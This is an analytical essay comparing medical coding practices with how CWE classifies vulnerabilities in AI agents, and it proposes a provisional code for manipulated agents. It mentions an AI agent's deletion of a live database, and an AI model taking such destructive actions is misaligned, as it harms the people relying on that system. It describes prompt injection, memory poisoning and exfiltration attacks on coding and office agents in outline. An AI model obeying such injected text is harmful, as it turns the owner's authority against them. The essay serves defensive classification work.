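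Having many unspecified cases suggests that doctors should keep better records, while having many "other" cases suggests that the list needs a new category. Statisticians can tell which problem they have only if coders record the two separately, and the rules don't always require this. CDC's *ICD 10 CM October 1 2026 FY27 Guidelines* (2026), which govern the American clinical version of ICD-10, let "other specified" stand for both when a category has no unspecified code.

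Coders can also hide missing information by assuming the usual cause. Before ICD's eighth revision, they assumed that an aortic aneurysm with no stated cause was due to syphilis. WHO warns anyone comparing trends over time that such assumptions change between revisions. A CNA that files every unexplained prompt injection under CWE-1427 makes the same kind of assumption.

### What a residual category hides

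Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied how classifications affect people's work and lives. In their 1999 book *Sorting Things Out*, they argued that every classification has residual categories, and that it matters who decides what counts as "other". They wanted designers to keep the views of both classifiers and the people being classified retrievable, so that the system could change later. In *Enacting silence*, Star and Bowker (2007) argued that exploring the silences that form around people in residual categories is ethical and political work.

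*Residual Categories* (Star, 2010) gives the example of a survey answer marked "incoherent", which may come from someone with Alzheimer's disease, a speaker of a minority language, or someone who is tired of surveys. Once these answers share a label, an analyst can't separate them without going back to the people who gave them.

Star also describes the early years of AIDS, when investigators associated the disease with gay men. Patients infected through blood transfusions and health workers with the disease remained uncategorised for several years. In hindsight these cases were very informative, because a disease that spreads through transfusions can't be explained by one group's way of life.

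Counting cases does not solve this problem. The official list of occupations in Australia and New Zealand puts jobs with too few workers into "not elsewhere classified". Star points out that this rule would put the Prime Minister there, and that a similar rule for diseases would do the same with a rare case of bubonic plague. A serious agent failure that occurred only once could be overlooked in the same way if MITRE waited for many cases before reviewing any.

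Bowker and Star argue from examples and don't measure how much harm residual categories do. Their ethical point also applies less directly to software, since CWE classifies mistakes, not people. But two companies with the same unlabelled flaw may never find out about each other, and their customers suffer as a result.

### When most patients were "not otherwise specified"

DSM-IV recognised only two specific eating disorders, anorexia nervosa and bulimia nervosa. Clinicians diagnosed every other clinically severe eating disorder as "eating disorder not otherwise specified" (EDNOS), which had no positive criteria of its own. Fairburn and Bohn (2005), in *Eating disorder NOS (EDNOS)*, combined four samples totalling 675 adult outpatients and found that EDNOS was the most common diagnosis in each sample.

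Despite this, nobody had studied how to treat these patients, apart from a small subgroup with binge eating disorder. In some countries they also faced limits on treatment or reimbursement. Fairburn and Bohn suspected that the residual label was partly to blame, because funders did not seem to prioritize such diagnoses.

The neglect is hard to defend because EDNOS appears to be about as severe as bulimia. Fairburn, Cooper and colleagues reported this in *The severity and status of eating disorder NOS* (2007), after interviewing 170 of 175 consecutive eligible patients at two British clinics. The patients with EDNOS had been ill for more than eight years on average.

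The same study tested whether the criteria for anorexia and bulimia were too strict. Relaxing them one at a time made little difference. With nearly all the changes applied together, half the sample still had EDNOS. The share fell further, to 36.5 per cent, only when the definition of a binge also included uncontrolled eating of small amounts. Most of the patients had mixed anorexic and bulimic features, rather than narrowly missing one diagnosis.

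DSM-5 relaxed the criteria in 2013, recognised binge eating disorder, and divided the residual category into "other specified" and "unspecified". Three studies show how much this helped:

- Ekeroth, Clinton and colleagues (2013), in *Clinical characteristics and distinctiveness of DSM-5 eating disorder diagnoses*, applied draft DSM-5 criteria to a database of 2,233 women at 34 Swedish treatment units.
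- Caudle, Pang and colleagues (2015), in *A retrospective study of the impact of DSM-5 on the diagnosis*, had one researcher apply both editions to the records of 285 consecutive patients in Melbourne.
- Jenkins, Mancuso and colleagues (2021), in *What is OSFED?*, used an algorithm to sort questionnaire answers from 390 patients of the same Melbourne service.

| Study | Residual share under DSM-IV | Residual share under DSM-5 |
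|---|---|---|
| Fairburn and Bohn | 60.0% | Not tested |
| Fairburn and colleagues | 60.0% | Not tested |
| Ekeroth and colleagues | 51.9% | 25.8% (draft criteria) |
| Caudle and colleagues | 34.7% | 11.2% |
| Jenkins and colleagues | Not tested | 33.8% |

The residual share fell by half or more in both studies that compared the two editions on the same patients. DSM-IV's requirement that a woman with anorexia had stopped menstruating accounts for much of the change in Melbourne. Of the 65 patients who moved from EDNOS to anorexia, 49 had not met it.

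The two Melbourne figures for DSM-5 are far apart, although they come from the same service. Caudle's reviewer could read clinical notes, including observations of patients at meals, and counted some people of normal weight as anorexic if they had lost a lot of weight. The algorithm used only the questionnaire. The patients were not all the same, but the difference in method probably explains a good part of the gap. The size of a residual category therefore depends on how much information the classifier has, as well as on the list of categories. *How Different Are Threshold and Other Specified Feeding and Eating Disorders?* still describes the "other specified" group as the largest share of eating disorder diagnoses and as neglected by researchers.

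Residual cases have proved difficult to divide into groups. Jenkins and colleagues expected to find one group of patients who binged or purged and another who restricted their food. Their cluster analysis of 104 residual patients found two clusters of 25 that did not match that division, and the other 54 patients fit neither cluster.

Ekeroth and colleagues found that many patients could qualify for either of two named subtypes, purging disorder and atypical anorexia, partly because the database had no measure of weight loss. When they changed which subtype the computer assigned first, the number of patients classified with purging disorder fell from 184 to 4. CWE risks the same problem with prompt injection. Both CWE-1039 and CWE-1427 can cover it, so the count for each may depend on which entry a CNA reads first.

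### Codes for conditions that nobody yet understands

A residual category mixes unrelated cases, so it is a poor way to track something new. ICD-10 reserves a block of codes, beginning with U, for provisionally classifying new diseases and for emergencies. WHO keeps some of these codes blank and asks countries to build them into their software in advance. When WHO gives one a meaning, coders can start using it without waiting for a new edition.

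| Code | Condition | Introduced by WHO | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| U07.0 | Vaping-related disorder | September 2019 | Which substance was injuring people's lungs |
| U07.1 | COVID-19, virus identified | Early 2020 | How the disease would progress and how to treat it |
| U07.2 | COVID-19, virus not identified | March 2020 | Whether the particular patient had the virus |
| U09.9 | Condition after COVID-19, unspecified | September 2020 | The cause, and which symptoms should count |

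WHO issued U07.0, a provisional code for vaping-related illness, while American investigators were still looking for the cause of a wave of severe lung injuries. Strong evidence against vitamin E acetate, an additive in some cannabis vaping liquids, came two months later. The code let countries count cases by the patients' shared history of vaping. But the United States did not adopt it until April 2020, when the wave had passed. Investigators had already counted about 2,800 hospital cases and deaths there through separate reports from state health departments. A provisional code is of limited use in an outbreak if countries take half a year to adopt it.

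In ICD-10, the code U07.1 covers COVID-19 cases confirmed by a laboratory test, and U07.2 covers cases diagnosed without that confirmation. Tests were scarce in the spring of 2020, and many people whose doctors believed they had died of COVID-19 had no laboratory result. Statisticians in England and Wales counted deaths under both codes, so they could include suspected cases and still separate them from confirmed ones. The American clinical version of ICD-10 adopted only U07.1.

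WHO created the code U09.9 for long COVID about a year before it published an agreed clinical definition. Until the United States adopted the code in October 2021, coders there used B94.8, which covers the after-effects of "other specified" infections, so long COVID was hidden among the after-effects of unrelated diseases. Even with the new code, doctors could differ about who had long COVID because there was no agreed definition, so early totals reflected how often doctors diagnosed it rather than how common it was.

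Provisional codes also tend to stay in use. CDC's guidelines from October 2026 still have a section on vaping-related disorders under U07.0, seven years after WHO issued the code as an emergency measure.

### Where unclassified flaws go now

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) has two residual labels that resemble ICD's pair. NVD uses "Insufficient Information" when the details of a flaw are unknown or unspecified, much like ICD's "unspecified". Its "Other" label differs from ICD's because NVD classifies flaws with only part of CWE, and "Other" means that this part doesn't cover the type of weakness. The label therefore combines flaws that have no CWE entry with flaws whose entry NVD doesn't use.

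NVD began with 19 CWE entries and expanded its selection considerably in 2016. The selection now has 130, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025). The list on NVD's website includes CWE-74 and CWE-77, the broad entries for injection and command injection, but none of the four AI-specific entries. It also omits CWE-250 (unnecessary privileges), CWE-349 (mixing untrusted with trusted data), CWE-356 (missing user interaction) and CWE-441 (the confused deputy). An analyst who kept to this list could not use any of the labels that come closest to describing the office assistant's failure, and would probably have to choose between a broad injection entry and "Other".

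This selection used to affect the CWE Top 25 as well. Before 2025, MITRE replaced any label outside the 130 entries with its nearest ancestor inside them, and dropped the label if it had none. The AI-specific entries would have fared badly under that rule:

- CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection, would have become ordinary command injection.
- CWE-1039, for fooled recognition systems, would have become Incorrect Comparison.
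- CWE-1434, for bad model settings, would have become Improper Initialization.
- CWE-1426, for unchecked model output, would have disappeared, because its only parent is not on the list.

MITRE dropped the rule for the 2025 ranking and used the CNAs' labels unchanged. As a result, CWE-250, MITRE's entry for excessive agency, kept its 88 records. MITRE calculates that the old rule would have counted them under CWE-269, Improper Privilege Management, for a total of 633.

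Broad CWE entries can also serve as unofficial catch-all categories. MITRE discourages using CWE-20, Improper Input Validation, partly because people often choose it when a report contains little information. For the 2025 ranking, MITRE selected 9,468 records, 24 per cent of the total, for possible relabelling because their labels were too abstract, commonly misused, or different from what keywords in the description suggested.

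There seems to be no published count of agent cases under NVD's two residual labels, so it is hard to say whether they collect there. The available evidence suggests that they go to the broad injection entries. Microsoft moved EchoLeak up to CWE-74, which MITRE discourages as a label, and GitHub filed the OpenClaw folder flaw under CWE-77. CWE-77 was also the most common label for both prompt injection and excessive agency in Shifat and colleagues' GitHub sample. However, some of those advisories did involve command injection, and the study could not have found cases under "Other" because it counted only CWE labels.

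A better test would be to draw random samples of records from the same year, one each from "Other", "Insufficient Information", CWE-20, CWE-74 and CWE-77, and one from all remaining labels. Reviewers who could not see the labels would mark which records involved a manipulated agent. If such records were much more common in the first five samples than in the last, agent cases would be collecting under those five labels. If they were concentrated under "Insufficient Information", that would be a reason to ask suppliers for more detail before adding anything to CWE.

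### A provisional code for manipulated agents

MITRE published CWE-1426 early but discourages CNAs from using it as a label, so MITRE can't use the label to collect many of the cases it would need to improve the entry. WHO takes the opposite approach with its emergency codes, which are vague but available for immediate use.

A provisional agent code could work the same way. Like CDC's first definition of AIDS, it should rest on a suspected mechanism. A suitable definition would be: "The product lets text from someone without the necessary authority direct an agent's actions." A CNA would use the code only if four conditions held:

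1. A language model chose the action and carried it out through a tool.
2. The model did so because of text from someone other than its current user, who had no right to order the action.
3. The action gave an attacker access to something, or changed something, against the owner's policy.
4. No existing entry explains why the text could direct the action.

The fourth condition will cause the most argument. A CNA could reasonably say that CWE-349 already covers the office assistant, which treated an outsider's text as trusted. But CWE-349 does not distinguish between accepting an outsider's information, which the assistant has to do, and obeying an outsider's instructions. Reviewers can settle the point only if CNAs record their reasoning, so the code should require short answers to five questions:

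- Who wrote the text, and how did it reach the model?
- What did the agent do, and whose permissions did it use?
- What check, if any, stood between the model and the tool?
- Which existing entry comes closest, and what does it leave out?
- What change stopped the attack?

These answers would give reviewers most of what they need to compare cases by mistake, point of entry, detection and remedy. One code could also cover both indirect injection and poisoned memory for now, because the first answer records the route, which reviewers could use to separate the cases later. Suppliers would not have to publish the hostile text.

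The code should have a confirmed and a suspected version, like U07.1 and U07.2. A case would count as confirmed if someone had reproduced the attack or had logs that connected the text to the action. Applied to cases discussed so far, the conditions give these results:

| Case | Provisional code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Office assistant and the pricing file | Confirmed, if the logs survive | Existing entries each describe only part of the failure |
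| EchoLeak | Suspected | Microsoft's public description gives little beyond "Ai command injection" |
| OpenClaw folder name | None | CWE-1427 fits |
| mcp-remote | None | Nobody had to manipulate a model, and CWE-78 fits |
| Millie, the customer chatbot | None | The user was the attacker |
| Replit's deletion of a live database | None | There was no attacker, so it belongs in an incident record |

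The threshold for review has to be low enough to reach. CIRCL's list of CWE-1427 records would grow by about 130 a year at this autumn's pace. If a quarter as many cases met the conditions, the code would gain roughly 30 records a year. Both the growth rate and the quarter are guesses, but on those figures a review could follow 30 confirmed records from at least five CNAs, or one year, whichever comes first. Requiring several CNAs would prevent one organisation's labelling habits from triggering the review.

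The review should also come early if a single case does very serious damage, for the reason Star gives about plague, or if the provisional code comes to hold more records than any permanent entry for manipulated agents. The latter happened with EDNOS, which became a more common diagnosis than any specific eating disorder.

The provisional code should close to new records after two years unless the body that approves permanent entries publishes a reason to renew it. Before then, reviewers would decide whether to turn it into one or more permanent entries, move its cases to existing ones, or withdraw it. Old records would keep the provisional label until someone reassigned them, so closing the code would not erase the cases.

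The required answers are also the proposal's main drawback. A busy CNA can avoid them by choosing CWE-77, and if many do, the code will miss the cases it was meant to collect. Allowing "unknown" as an answer would help, as long as a CNA that didn't know how the text reached the model could use only the suspected version.

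## Do the proposed agent-specific entries hold up?

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that publishes security guidance, has proposed going straight to permanent entries. Its draft research note of March 2026 sets out six, which would apply to an agent such as the office assistant roughly as follows:

- goal misalignment through injected instructions: an outsider's text replaces the task the employee set;
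- excessive autonomy: the assistant takes important actions with too little human control;
- unverified messages between agents: it acts on another agent's message without checking it;
- behavioural drift: its behaviour gradually departs from what the company approved;
- memory poisoning: it saves hostile text and relies on it later;
- privilege escalation through delegation: it gets something done that the employee has no right to do, by passing the task to a more powerful agent.

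### Four OpenClaw flaws and one cause

The Alliance's best argument is that four flaws in OpenClaw, the personal AI assistant, have different CWE labels but the same architectural cause. If so, they are a software case of McKusick's "many from one". Anyone who counts records by label would see four unrelated bugs, and OpenClaw's developers could fix each one without changing the design that produced them.

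Flaws that share a cause should share a fix, and two flaws in OpenClaw show how hard that test is to pass. In one, a hostile folder name could add instructions to the system prompt, and the developers fixed it by stripping characters from the name. In the other, the software sent an access token to a server address that it took from a link. Neither cleaning up folder names nor checking the link would fix both flaws. In both cases OpenClaw trusted something that an outsider could control, but so does a website with an SQL injection flaw. A cause that broad belongs near the top of CWE's hierarchy, where entries are too general to identify what a developer should fix.

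The variety of labels is also weaker evidence than it seems. MITRE and Snyk labelled the flaw involving the link differently, so some of the differences between the labels in OpenClaw's records may come from who assigned them.

If one design change would have prevented all four flaws, though, that would be a good argument for one new entry, or for a grouping that lets people find the four together. It is hard to see how it would support six new entries.

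The architectural cause may not need a new entry. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026), a review of 85 papers, similarly attributes the insecurity of agents to "architectural coupling", in which weak isolation between an agent's parts lets a flaw in one part spread to the others. CWE has long had an entry for this, CWE-653, Improper Isolation or Compartmentalization. According to a note in MITRE's *CWE-250*, the entry for unnecessary privileges, CWE-653 is about giving each privilege a separate component, while CWE-250 is about giving each component as little privilege as possible. If poor isolation is what the four OpenClaw flaws share, CWE-653 was already a suitable label for them.

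### Results for the six proposals

A new entry should name a mistake, not just an attack or an outcome. It should tell developers something they need to know that the closest existing entries leave out, and it should point to its own remedy. Two analysts should also be able to agree on which cases it covers. These requirements follow from the test for merging and dividing weaknesses, except the last, which is added because CNAs already disagree so often.

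| Proposal | Does it name a mistake? | Closest existing entries | What they would miss | Would two analysts agree? | Distinct remedy? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal misalignment through injected instructions | No, an attack and its outcome | CWE-1427, CWE-349, CWE-77 | That an outsider's text directed the use of the owner's authority | Not as named | Yes, for indirect injection | Narrow and rename |
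| Excessive autonomy | Partly | CWE-250, CWE-356, CWE-269 | Very little | No, because "excessive" has no threshold | No | Use existing entries |
| Unverified messages between agents | Yes | CWE-345, CWE-862 | Genuine messages from a manipulated agent | Yes, if the message is forged | No | Use existing entries for forged messages |
| Behavioural drift | No, an outcome | CWE-440, CWE-1434 | That the behaviour changed over time | No | No, it depends on the cause | Reject |
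| Memory poisoning | No, an attack | CWE-501, CWE-349, CWE-345 | That the danger returns when the agent recalls the text | Yes, once "memory" has a definition | Yes | Rename and keep |
| Privilege escalation through delegation | No, an outcome | CWE-863, CWE-862, CWE-269, CWE-441 | How the request passed from agent to agent | Yes, if they know which check failed | No | Use existing entries |

Only two of the six identify something that CWE cannot already express reasonably well, and neither has a suitable name.

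### Injected instructions

The theft of the pricing file shows that the gap is real. CWE-77, CWE-1427 and CWE-349 each describe only part of the theft, and a CNA that chose any one of them would leave out the fact most useful for the repair, that a stranger's text directed how the employee's authority was used.

The Alliance's name also omits that fact. It describes the attacker's action, injecting instructions, and the result, a misaligned goal. "Misalignment" is also an awkward word here because AI researchers generally use it for a model whose goals differ from those its developers intended, which can happen without an attacker.

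The name would also cover cases that need different fixes. Eclipse Theia, a platform for building code editors, had a flaw that let an attacker replace the AI's system instructions by putting prompt template files in a code repository that someone then opened in Theia. Combined with other features, this could leak data or run commands. An analyst would surely file it under goal misalignment through injected instructions. But Theia didn't need to take system instructions from an untrusted repository, so its developers could stop loading them. A similar fix isn't available for the office assistant, because its maker can't stop it from reading strangers' mail.

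According to CIRCL, the Theia record has two labels, CWE-1427 and CWE-829 (Inclusion of Functionality from Untrusted Control Sphere). CWE-829 describes the mistake quite well and suggests the right fix.

The provisional code's definition is a better starting point because it depends on whether the text's author had the authority to direct the agent. The code's fourth condition, that no existing entry explains the failure, would exclude Theia and include the office assistant. If the Alliance's proposal were amended along these lines, it would be nearly the same as the provisional code. They would still differ on timing, and the small number of well-documented cases is a reason to start with the provisional version.

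### Poisoned memory

Of the proposed entries, memory poisoning has the strongest case for inclusion, because the fix for indirect injection doesn't stop it. But it could plausibly fall under an existing entry, CWE-501 (Trust Boundary Violation), which covers mixing trusted and untrusted data in the same structure.

A typical case of CWE-501 is a website that stores a username in a visitor's session before checking that the visitor has logged in. Other parts of the site treat session data as already checked, so they later accept the visitor as that user. An agent makes much the same mistake when it saves an instruction from a customer's PDF and weeks later treats it as company policy.

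The usual repairs only partly carry over to agents. A website can check a username before storing it because the visitor either has logged in or hasn't, but no comparable check can establish that a paragraph of English is safe for an agent to remember. Developers of both websites and agents can store checked and unchecked data separately. In an agent, though, that separation ends when the agent recalls an entry, because the text then goes into the model's input along with everything else. The developer therefore has to store the source of each entry and restrict what the agent may do whenever it recalls something from an outsider. CWE-501 would not lead a developer to add that restriction.

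This is a good argument for a more specific entry under CWE-501. In October, MITRE made it easier to explain how such an entry relates to its parent. In CWE 5.0, a relationship between two entries can record how they differ, for instance that the child concerns a more specific kind of resource (MITRE, *News & Events*, 2026). Here the resource would be an agent's stored memory.

The definition would have to specify what counts as memory. At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, researchers presented attacks on coding agents, including a demonstration on OpenAI's Codex. *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)*, a summary by the security company PointGuard AI, describes the Codex attack as taking two passes. The attacker writes an issue, a bug report or request that outsiders can often post on a software project's page. On the first pass, the project's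 automated workflow copies the attacker's text into AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for coding agents. On the second, Codex loads the file and treats the text as authoritative.

One analyst might call the Codex demonstration memory poisoning, because text saved in one run took effect in the next. Another might say that AGENTS.md is a configuration file and choose CWE-1427, as VulDB did for DeepSeek-Reasonix. The two cases may well differ, because VulDB's record doesn't show that the agent had saved the hostile text. A definition that covered anything an agent writes in one session and relies on in another would include the Codex demonstration, whether or not the product calls the file "memory". It would also suggest the simple precaution, for this case, of stopping the agent from writing to files that it will later obey.

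A workable definition might read: "The product saves text from an untrusted source for an agent's later use without preserving its source or limiting its influence." An analyst can check each part of this definition by examining the product, even if no attack has occurred.

### Autonomy and approval

In explaining "Excessive Agency", the other name for CWE-250, MITRE mentions excessive functionality and permissions, and adds that the term might apply to multiple weaknesses. Functionality and permissions determine what an agent can do, while autonomy concerns what it may do without asking. An agent with only the permissions it needs can still use them at the wrong moment.

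When the Alliance published its note in March, CWE had no good entry for the part of excessive autonomy that CWE-250 leaves out. The revised CWE-356 has covered it since October. The Alliance could fairly say that MITRE's revision confirms the gap it noticed, but a separate entry would now add little.

Analysts would also struggle to apply it. In the same summary, PointGuard AI describes a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent could fetch pages from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, because the site was on a preapproved list. An attacker could use those requests to secretly send out data from the agent's environment. One analyst could call this excessive autonomy, because nobody approved the particular request. Another could say that the agent had too much access, and a third that the attacker had changed the agent's goal.

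CWE-250 and CWE-356 would at least give the analysts two specific questions to examine: whether the agent needed to reach Hugging Face at all and, if it did, whether a person should have approved the transfer. Depending on the answers, the fix might be to remove the access, or to keep it and add an approval step.

It is also difficult to decide which permissions are excessive, but there is often something to compare them with. MITRE rates comparing a compiled program with its permission manifest, the list of permissions it requests, as a highly cost-effective way to find unnecessary privileges. Few products have a similar list of actions that require a person's approval. MITRE also warns that tools that monitor a running program's privileges are unlikely to detect problems with business rules. An assistant that sends a confidential price list from an account with permission to send mail would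 probably pass such a check.

MITRE notes that CWE-250 and two other entries on privileges, CWE-271 and CWE-272, are closely related and may already overlap, and that people interpret "least privilege" in several ways. Another entry based on the word "excessive" would probably make both problems worse.

### Messages and delegation between agents

The proposal about unverified messages comes closest to naming a mistake in ordinary CWE terms. Suppose the company also has an accounts agent, which issues refunds when the office assistant asks. If the accounts agent accepts any message that claims to come from the assistant, an attacker on the network can forge one. CWE-345, Insufficient Verification of Data Authenticity, describes this mistake well. The remedy is to authenticate the sender, as in any system whose components exchange messages, with or without a language model.

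The case is harder if the outsider's email gets the real assistant to ask for a refund. The request then does come from the assistant, so the accounts agent could verify its signature and still pay the attacker. Infectious jailbreaks, the attacks in Chu's survey that spread from one agent to others, also get past sender checks because each agent passes on the hostile text under its own name.

The proposal therefore covers two mistakes that need different fixes. CWE-345 is adequate for forged messages. Messages from a manipulated assistant belong with indirect injection because the assistant, like a hostile web page, is a source of text that should not control the accounts agent.

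Delegation has a similar structure. Say that the employee may not issue refunds but asks the assistant to "sort out" a customer's complaint, and the assistant passes the job to the accounts agent. The employee has now obtained a refund that they had no right to order. "Privilege escalation" describes that result, and the mistake depends on what the accounts agent checked:

- If it checked nothing, the weakness is CWE-862, Missing Authorization.
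- If it checked that the assistant was allowed to contact it, but not that the employee was allowed to order refunds, the weakness is CWE-863, Incorrect Authorization.
- If the assistant's message hid the employee's part in the request, CWE-441, the entry for the confused deputy, may also apply.

CWE-269, Improper Privilege Management, covers all of this in general terms but is less specific about the fix. In each case, the developers should send the employee's identity with the request and have the accounts agent check it before paying. Web services that call one another need the same arrangement.

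The existing labels do lose some detail. If five agents handle a request in turn, a CVE record labelled CWE-863 doesn't show where the employee's identity disappeared. A general entry for delegation wouldn't show this either, but the supplier can explain it in the description. The identity check also doesn't prevent indirect injection through a hostile email to an employee who *is* allowed to issue refunds, because the accounts agent would find an authorised name on the request.

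Entries about messages and delegation between agents are also harder to apply because the meaning of "agent" is unsettled. OWASP reports, in a document on scoring vulnerabilities in AI systems, that industry, standards bodies and researchers still have no widely accepted definition of agentic AI. MITRE's CWE list also uses the word in a different sense for hardware, in CWE-1268, which covers privileges that are not assigned consistently "Between Control and Data Agents". Two analysts could agree that a permission check failed but disagree about whether the component that made the request was an agent. CWE-862 and CWE-863 avoid this problem because they apply to any actor.

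### Behavioural drift

Drift is the weakest of the six proposals. An assistant that used to ask before sending files, and now often doesn't, has plainly changed for the worse. But that description would fit several causes:

- The model's supplier may have replaced it with a new version. The assistant's maker can keep the old version until it has tested the new one.
- Somebody may have changed a setting such as temperature. CWE-1434 covers this if the change produces too many errors.
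- The assistant may have saved misleading text. This is the memory problem again if the text came from an untrusted source.
- The staff may have begun giving it different work, in which case the product may not have changed at all.

A label for drift would lead a developer to look for a cause, which the developer would presumably have done without it. The nearest general entry, CWE-440, Expected Behavior Violation, has the same limitation.

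Analysts could also disagree about whether any drift had occurred. For CWE-1427, MITRE recommends running the same test several times, because a model's answers vary, and testing again whenever the model or its weights change. Even so, rare failures are hard to count. Suppose the assistant used to send a file without permission once in 1,000 requests, and now does so five times in 1,000. An analyst who makes 200 test requests has about a 37 per cent chance of seeing no failures. That analyst could easily report that nothing had changed, while a colleague who saw two failures would report drift.

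The proposal includes a narrower weakness, which is the failure to retest an agent after its model changes. A maker might test its assistant's resistance to hostile email with one model, then let the supplier substitute another. The earlier results would no longer apply, and an attacker could exploit the difference between the models. This weakness might deserve an entry if investigators find that it has contributed to real vulnerabilities, although CWE-1357, Reliance on Insufficiently Trustworthy Component, may already be close enough. Without such a weakness, a change in behaviour belongs in an incident record, for the same reason as Replit's deletion of a live database.

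### How much weight the Alliance's note can bear

The note is a draft, and an editor would normally catch some of its faults. For example, it counts 963 weaknesses in CWE, but MITRE counted 944 in the version current in March 2026 and still only 956 in October. The error doesn't affect the arguments for any of the six entries, but it matters a little because the note's main claim is that nothing on the list fits.

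That claim is also too strong on the note's own evidence. The Alliance concludes that none of its cases mapped cleanly to CWE, but accepts CWE-78, OS command injection, as the correct label for the flaw in mcp-remote. CWE-78 doesn't record that the software connects AI applications to tools, but it doesn't record the purpose of any other program either, such as handling payroll. If a label must also describe the setting to map "cleanly", almost no vulnerability maps cleanly to CWE.

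The references to ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, are unreliable too. The Alliance gives the right identifier for prompt injection, AML.T0051, but it lists AML.T0053 as "LLM Jailbreak". ATLAS uses that number for AI Agent Tool Invocation, according to PromptRiskDB's *AI Agent Tool Invocation*. In that technique, an attacker who has access to an agent uses the agent's tools, which may not require a jailbreak. Anyone who copied the identifier into a security tool would be tracking the wrong attack.

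The Alliance matches its six proposals to the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of risks and mitigations that OWASP (2025) released in December. It includes Agent Behavior Hijacking, Tool Misuse and Exploitation, and Identity and Privilege Abuse. The match is some evidence that other specialists worry about the same failures. It is much weaker evidence that each failure comes from a single mistake, since OWASP did not set out to list mistakes. In Shifat and colleagues' sample of GitHub advisories, a single OWASP risk came with many different CWE labels.

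Perhaps most importantly, the Alliance reports no trial in which two people sorted the same cases independently. It argues that existing labels scatter related flaws, so it needs some evidence that analysts would apply its new labels more consistently.

The Alliance can be partly excused for this because it wrote before MITRE published its AI view in April, when someone looking for AI weaknesses in CWE had no obvious place to start. Even now the view is not much help with these six proposals. Setting aside the AI-specific CWE-1427, the table's closest matches include eight entries that apply to software in general and predate the view: CWE-77, 250, 269, 345, 349, 501, 862 and 863. Only CWE-77, CWE-250 and CWE-862 appear in the April edition of MITRE's *CWE VIEW* for AI products. A CNA that searched only there would miss the entries for forged messages and incorrect permission checks, and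 might reasonably conclude that CWE had nothing suitable. Adding the other five to the view would take MITRE far less work than writing new entries, and would address part of the Alliance's complaint.

### Other proposals, and MITRE's response

Hossain and colleagues offer a more systematic alternative. They screened 743 records, kept 85 papers from 2023 to 2025, and sorted the vulnerabilities into 13 types across four layers of an agent (perception, brain, action and interaction). A second reviewer independently classified 15 of the papers and agreed with the first on 94 per cent of the vulnerability types, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88.

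That is much better evidence of consistency than the Alliance provides, but the reviewers were only deciding what kind of attack each paper was about. People can fairly easily agree that a paper is about prompt injection, but agreeing on why a particular product was open to it is much harder. *Prompt Injection*, a web page that maps this one technique to several security frameworks, lists six CWE entries for it: CWE-77, CWE-94, CWE-95, CWE-116, CWE-1426 and CWE-1427.

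The check also provides little evidence about the actions that distinguish agents from chatbots. About 66 per cent of the papers concerned the perception layer, which includes prompt injection and jailbreaking. Only four papers (4.7 per cent) concerned the action layer, which includes tool misuse, code injection and sandbox escape, so a sample of 15 could hardly have tested those types. Most of the scheme's types would fail the first requirement for a CWE entry anyway, because they are attacks, as prompt injection and jailbreaking are. Code injection is an exception, but CWE has listed it for years as CWE-94.

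The proposals that have succeeded came through MITRE's own process. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted CWE-1427 in June 2024. The CWE AI Working Group discussed it over several meetings, and MITRE published it that November. It names a mistake and, for inputs with a fixed format, points to a clear remedy. CNAs have nevertheless used it inconsistently, largely because it is unclear where indirect injection fits. CWE-1426, which the working group wrote itself, also names a mistake, but MITRE says people often misinterpret it. Expert review evidently doesn't guarantee that others will apply an entry as intended, which is a reason to test a definition on real cases before publishing it.

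The working group would be the natural place for the Alliance to take its ideas. According to MITRE's *Working Groups*, stakeholders from the CWE and CVE communities set it up to find and fix gaps in CWE's coverage of AI. Cisco says the group reviews AI-related submissions through the Content Development Repository, a public site where people can follow and comment on suggested changes to CWE.

Anyone can begin the process with a web form. For a new weakness, MITRE's *Contribute Weakness Content to CWE* requires contact information, details of the submission, related weaknesses and references. MITRE also warns that submissions not focused on weaknesses are a common problem and may be delayed or fail. Four of the Alliance's six names would probably meet that objection because they describe an attack or an outcome. The requirement to list related weaknesses would help by making the Alliance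 explain what CWE-501 lacks for poisoned memory, or why CWE-863 is not enough for delegation.

No agent-specific submission appears to have reached the repository, from the Alliance or anyone else, and MITRE does not seem to have replied publicly to the note. The two main CWE releases since March added none of the six entries. A research note is not a submission, so MITRE had no formal proposal to accept or refuse, and the omission does not show that it considered and rejected the entries. The revised CWE-356 is the closest MITRE has come to a response so far.

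## Could combined codes avoid the choice between merging and dividing?

The Cloud Security Alliance's proposals and MITRE's existing entries are all predefined categories. Somebody has to decide in advance whether a hostile email and a poisoned memory are one weakness or two, and everyone who uses the list has to accept that decision. Medicine has begun to use an alternative called combined coding, in which a coder gives a case a core code and adds further codes for its features. Analysts can then count the cases together or separately without changing the list.

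### How ICD-11 codes a broken hip

ICD-11 is built on a foundation, a network of diseases, injuries and other health concepts in which a condition can have several parents. WHO calls this multiple parenting. Cancer of the duodenum, part of the small intestine, can be placed under both cancers and diseases of the digestive system. But statisticians need to count each death only once, so WHO derives simpler lists from the foundation for particular uses. In the list for statistics on illness and death, duodenal cancer has its main place among the cancers.

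The core codes in such a list are *stem codes*, which a coder can use alone. Some combine several facts. The code for adenocarcinoma of the duodenum, for example, gives both the type of tumour and its site. If no stem code contains all the facts, the coder can add *extension codes*, which cannot be used alone, for details such as severity, timing or the side of the body.

Mabon, Steinum and Chute (2022), in *Postcoordination of codes in ICD-11*, give the example of a patient who trips over a loose rug at home and breaks the right hip. The coder builds the description in four steps:

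1. NC72.30 is the stem code for this kind of hip fracture.
2. Three extension codes add that it was on the right (XK9K), that the break ran straight across the bone (XJ5V7), and that it was closed (XJ44E).
3. A second stem code, PA60, records an accidental fall from less than a metre.
4. Two more extension codes add the rug (XE3WK) and the home (XE266).

The result is `NC72.30&XK9K&XJ5V7&XJ44E/PA60&XE3WK&XE266`. An ampersand attaches an extension code, and a slash joins one stem code to another. The classification doesn't need a separate category for hip fractures caused by rugs. A hospital can use this record to count hip fractures, and a safety agency can use it to count falls over rugs, whichever bone broke.

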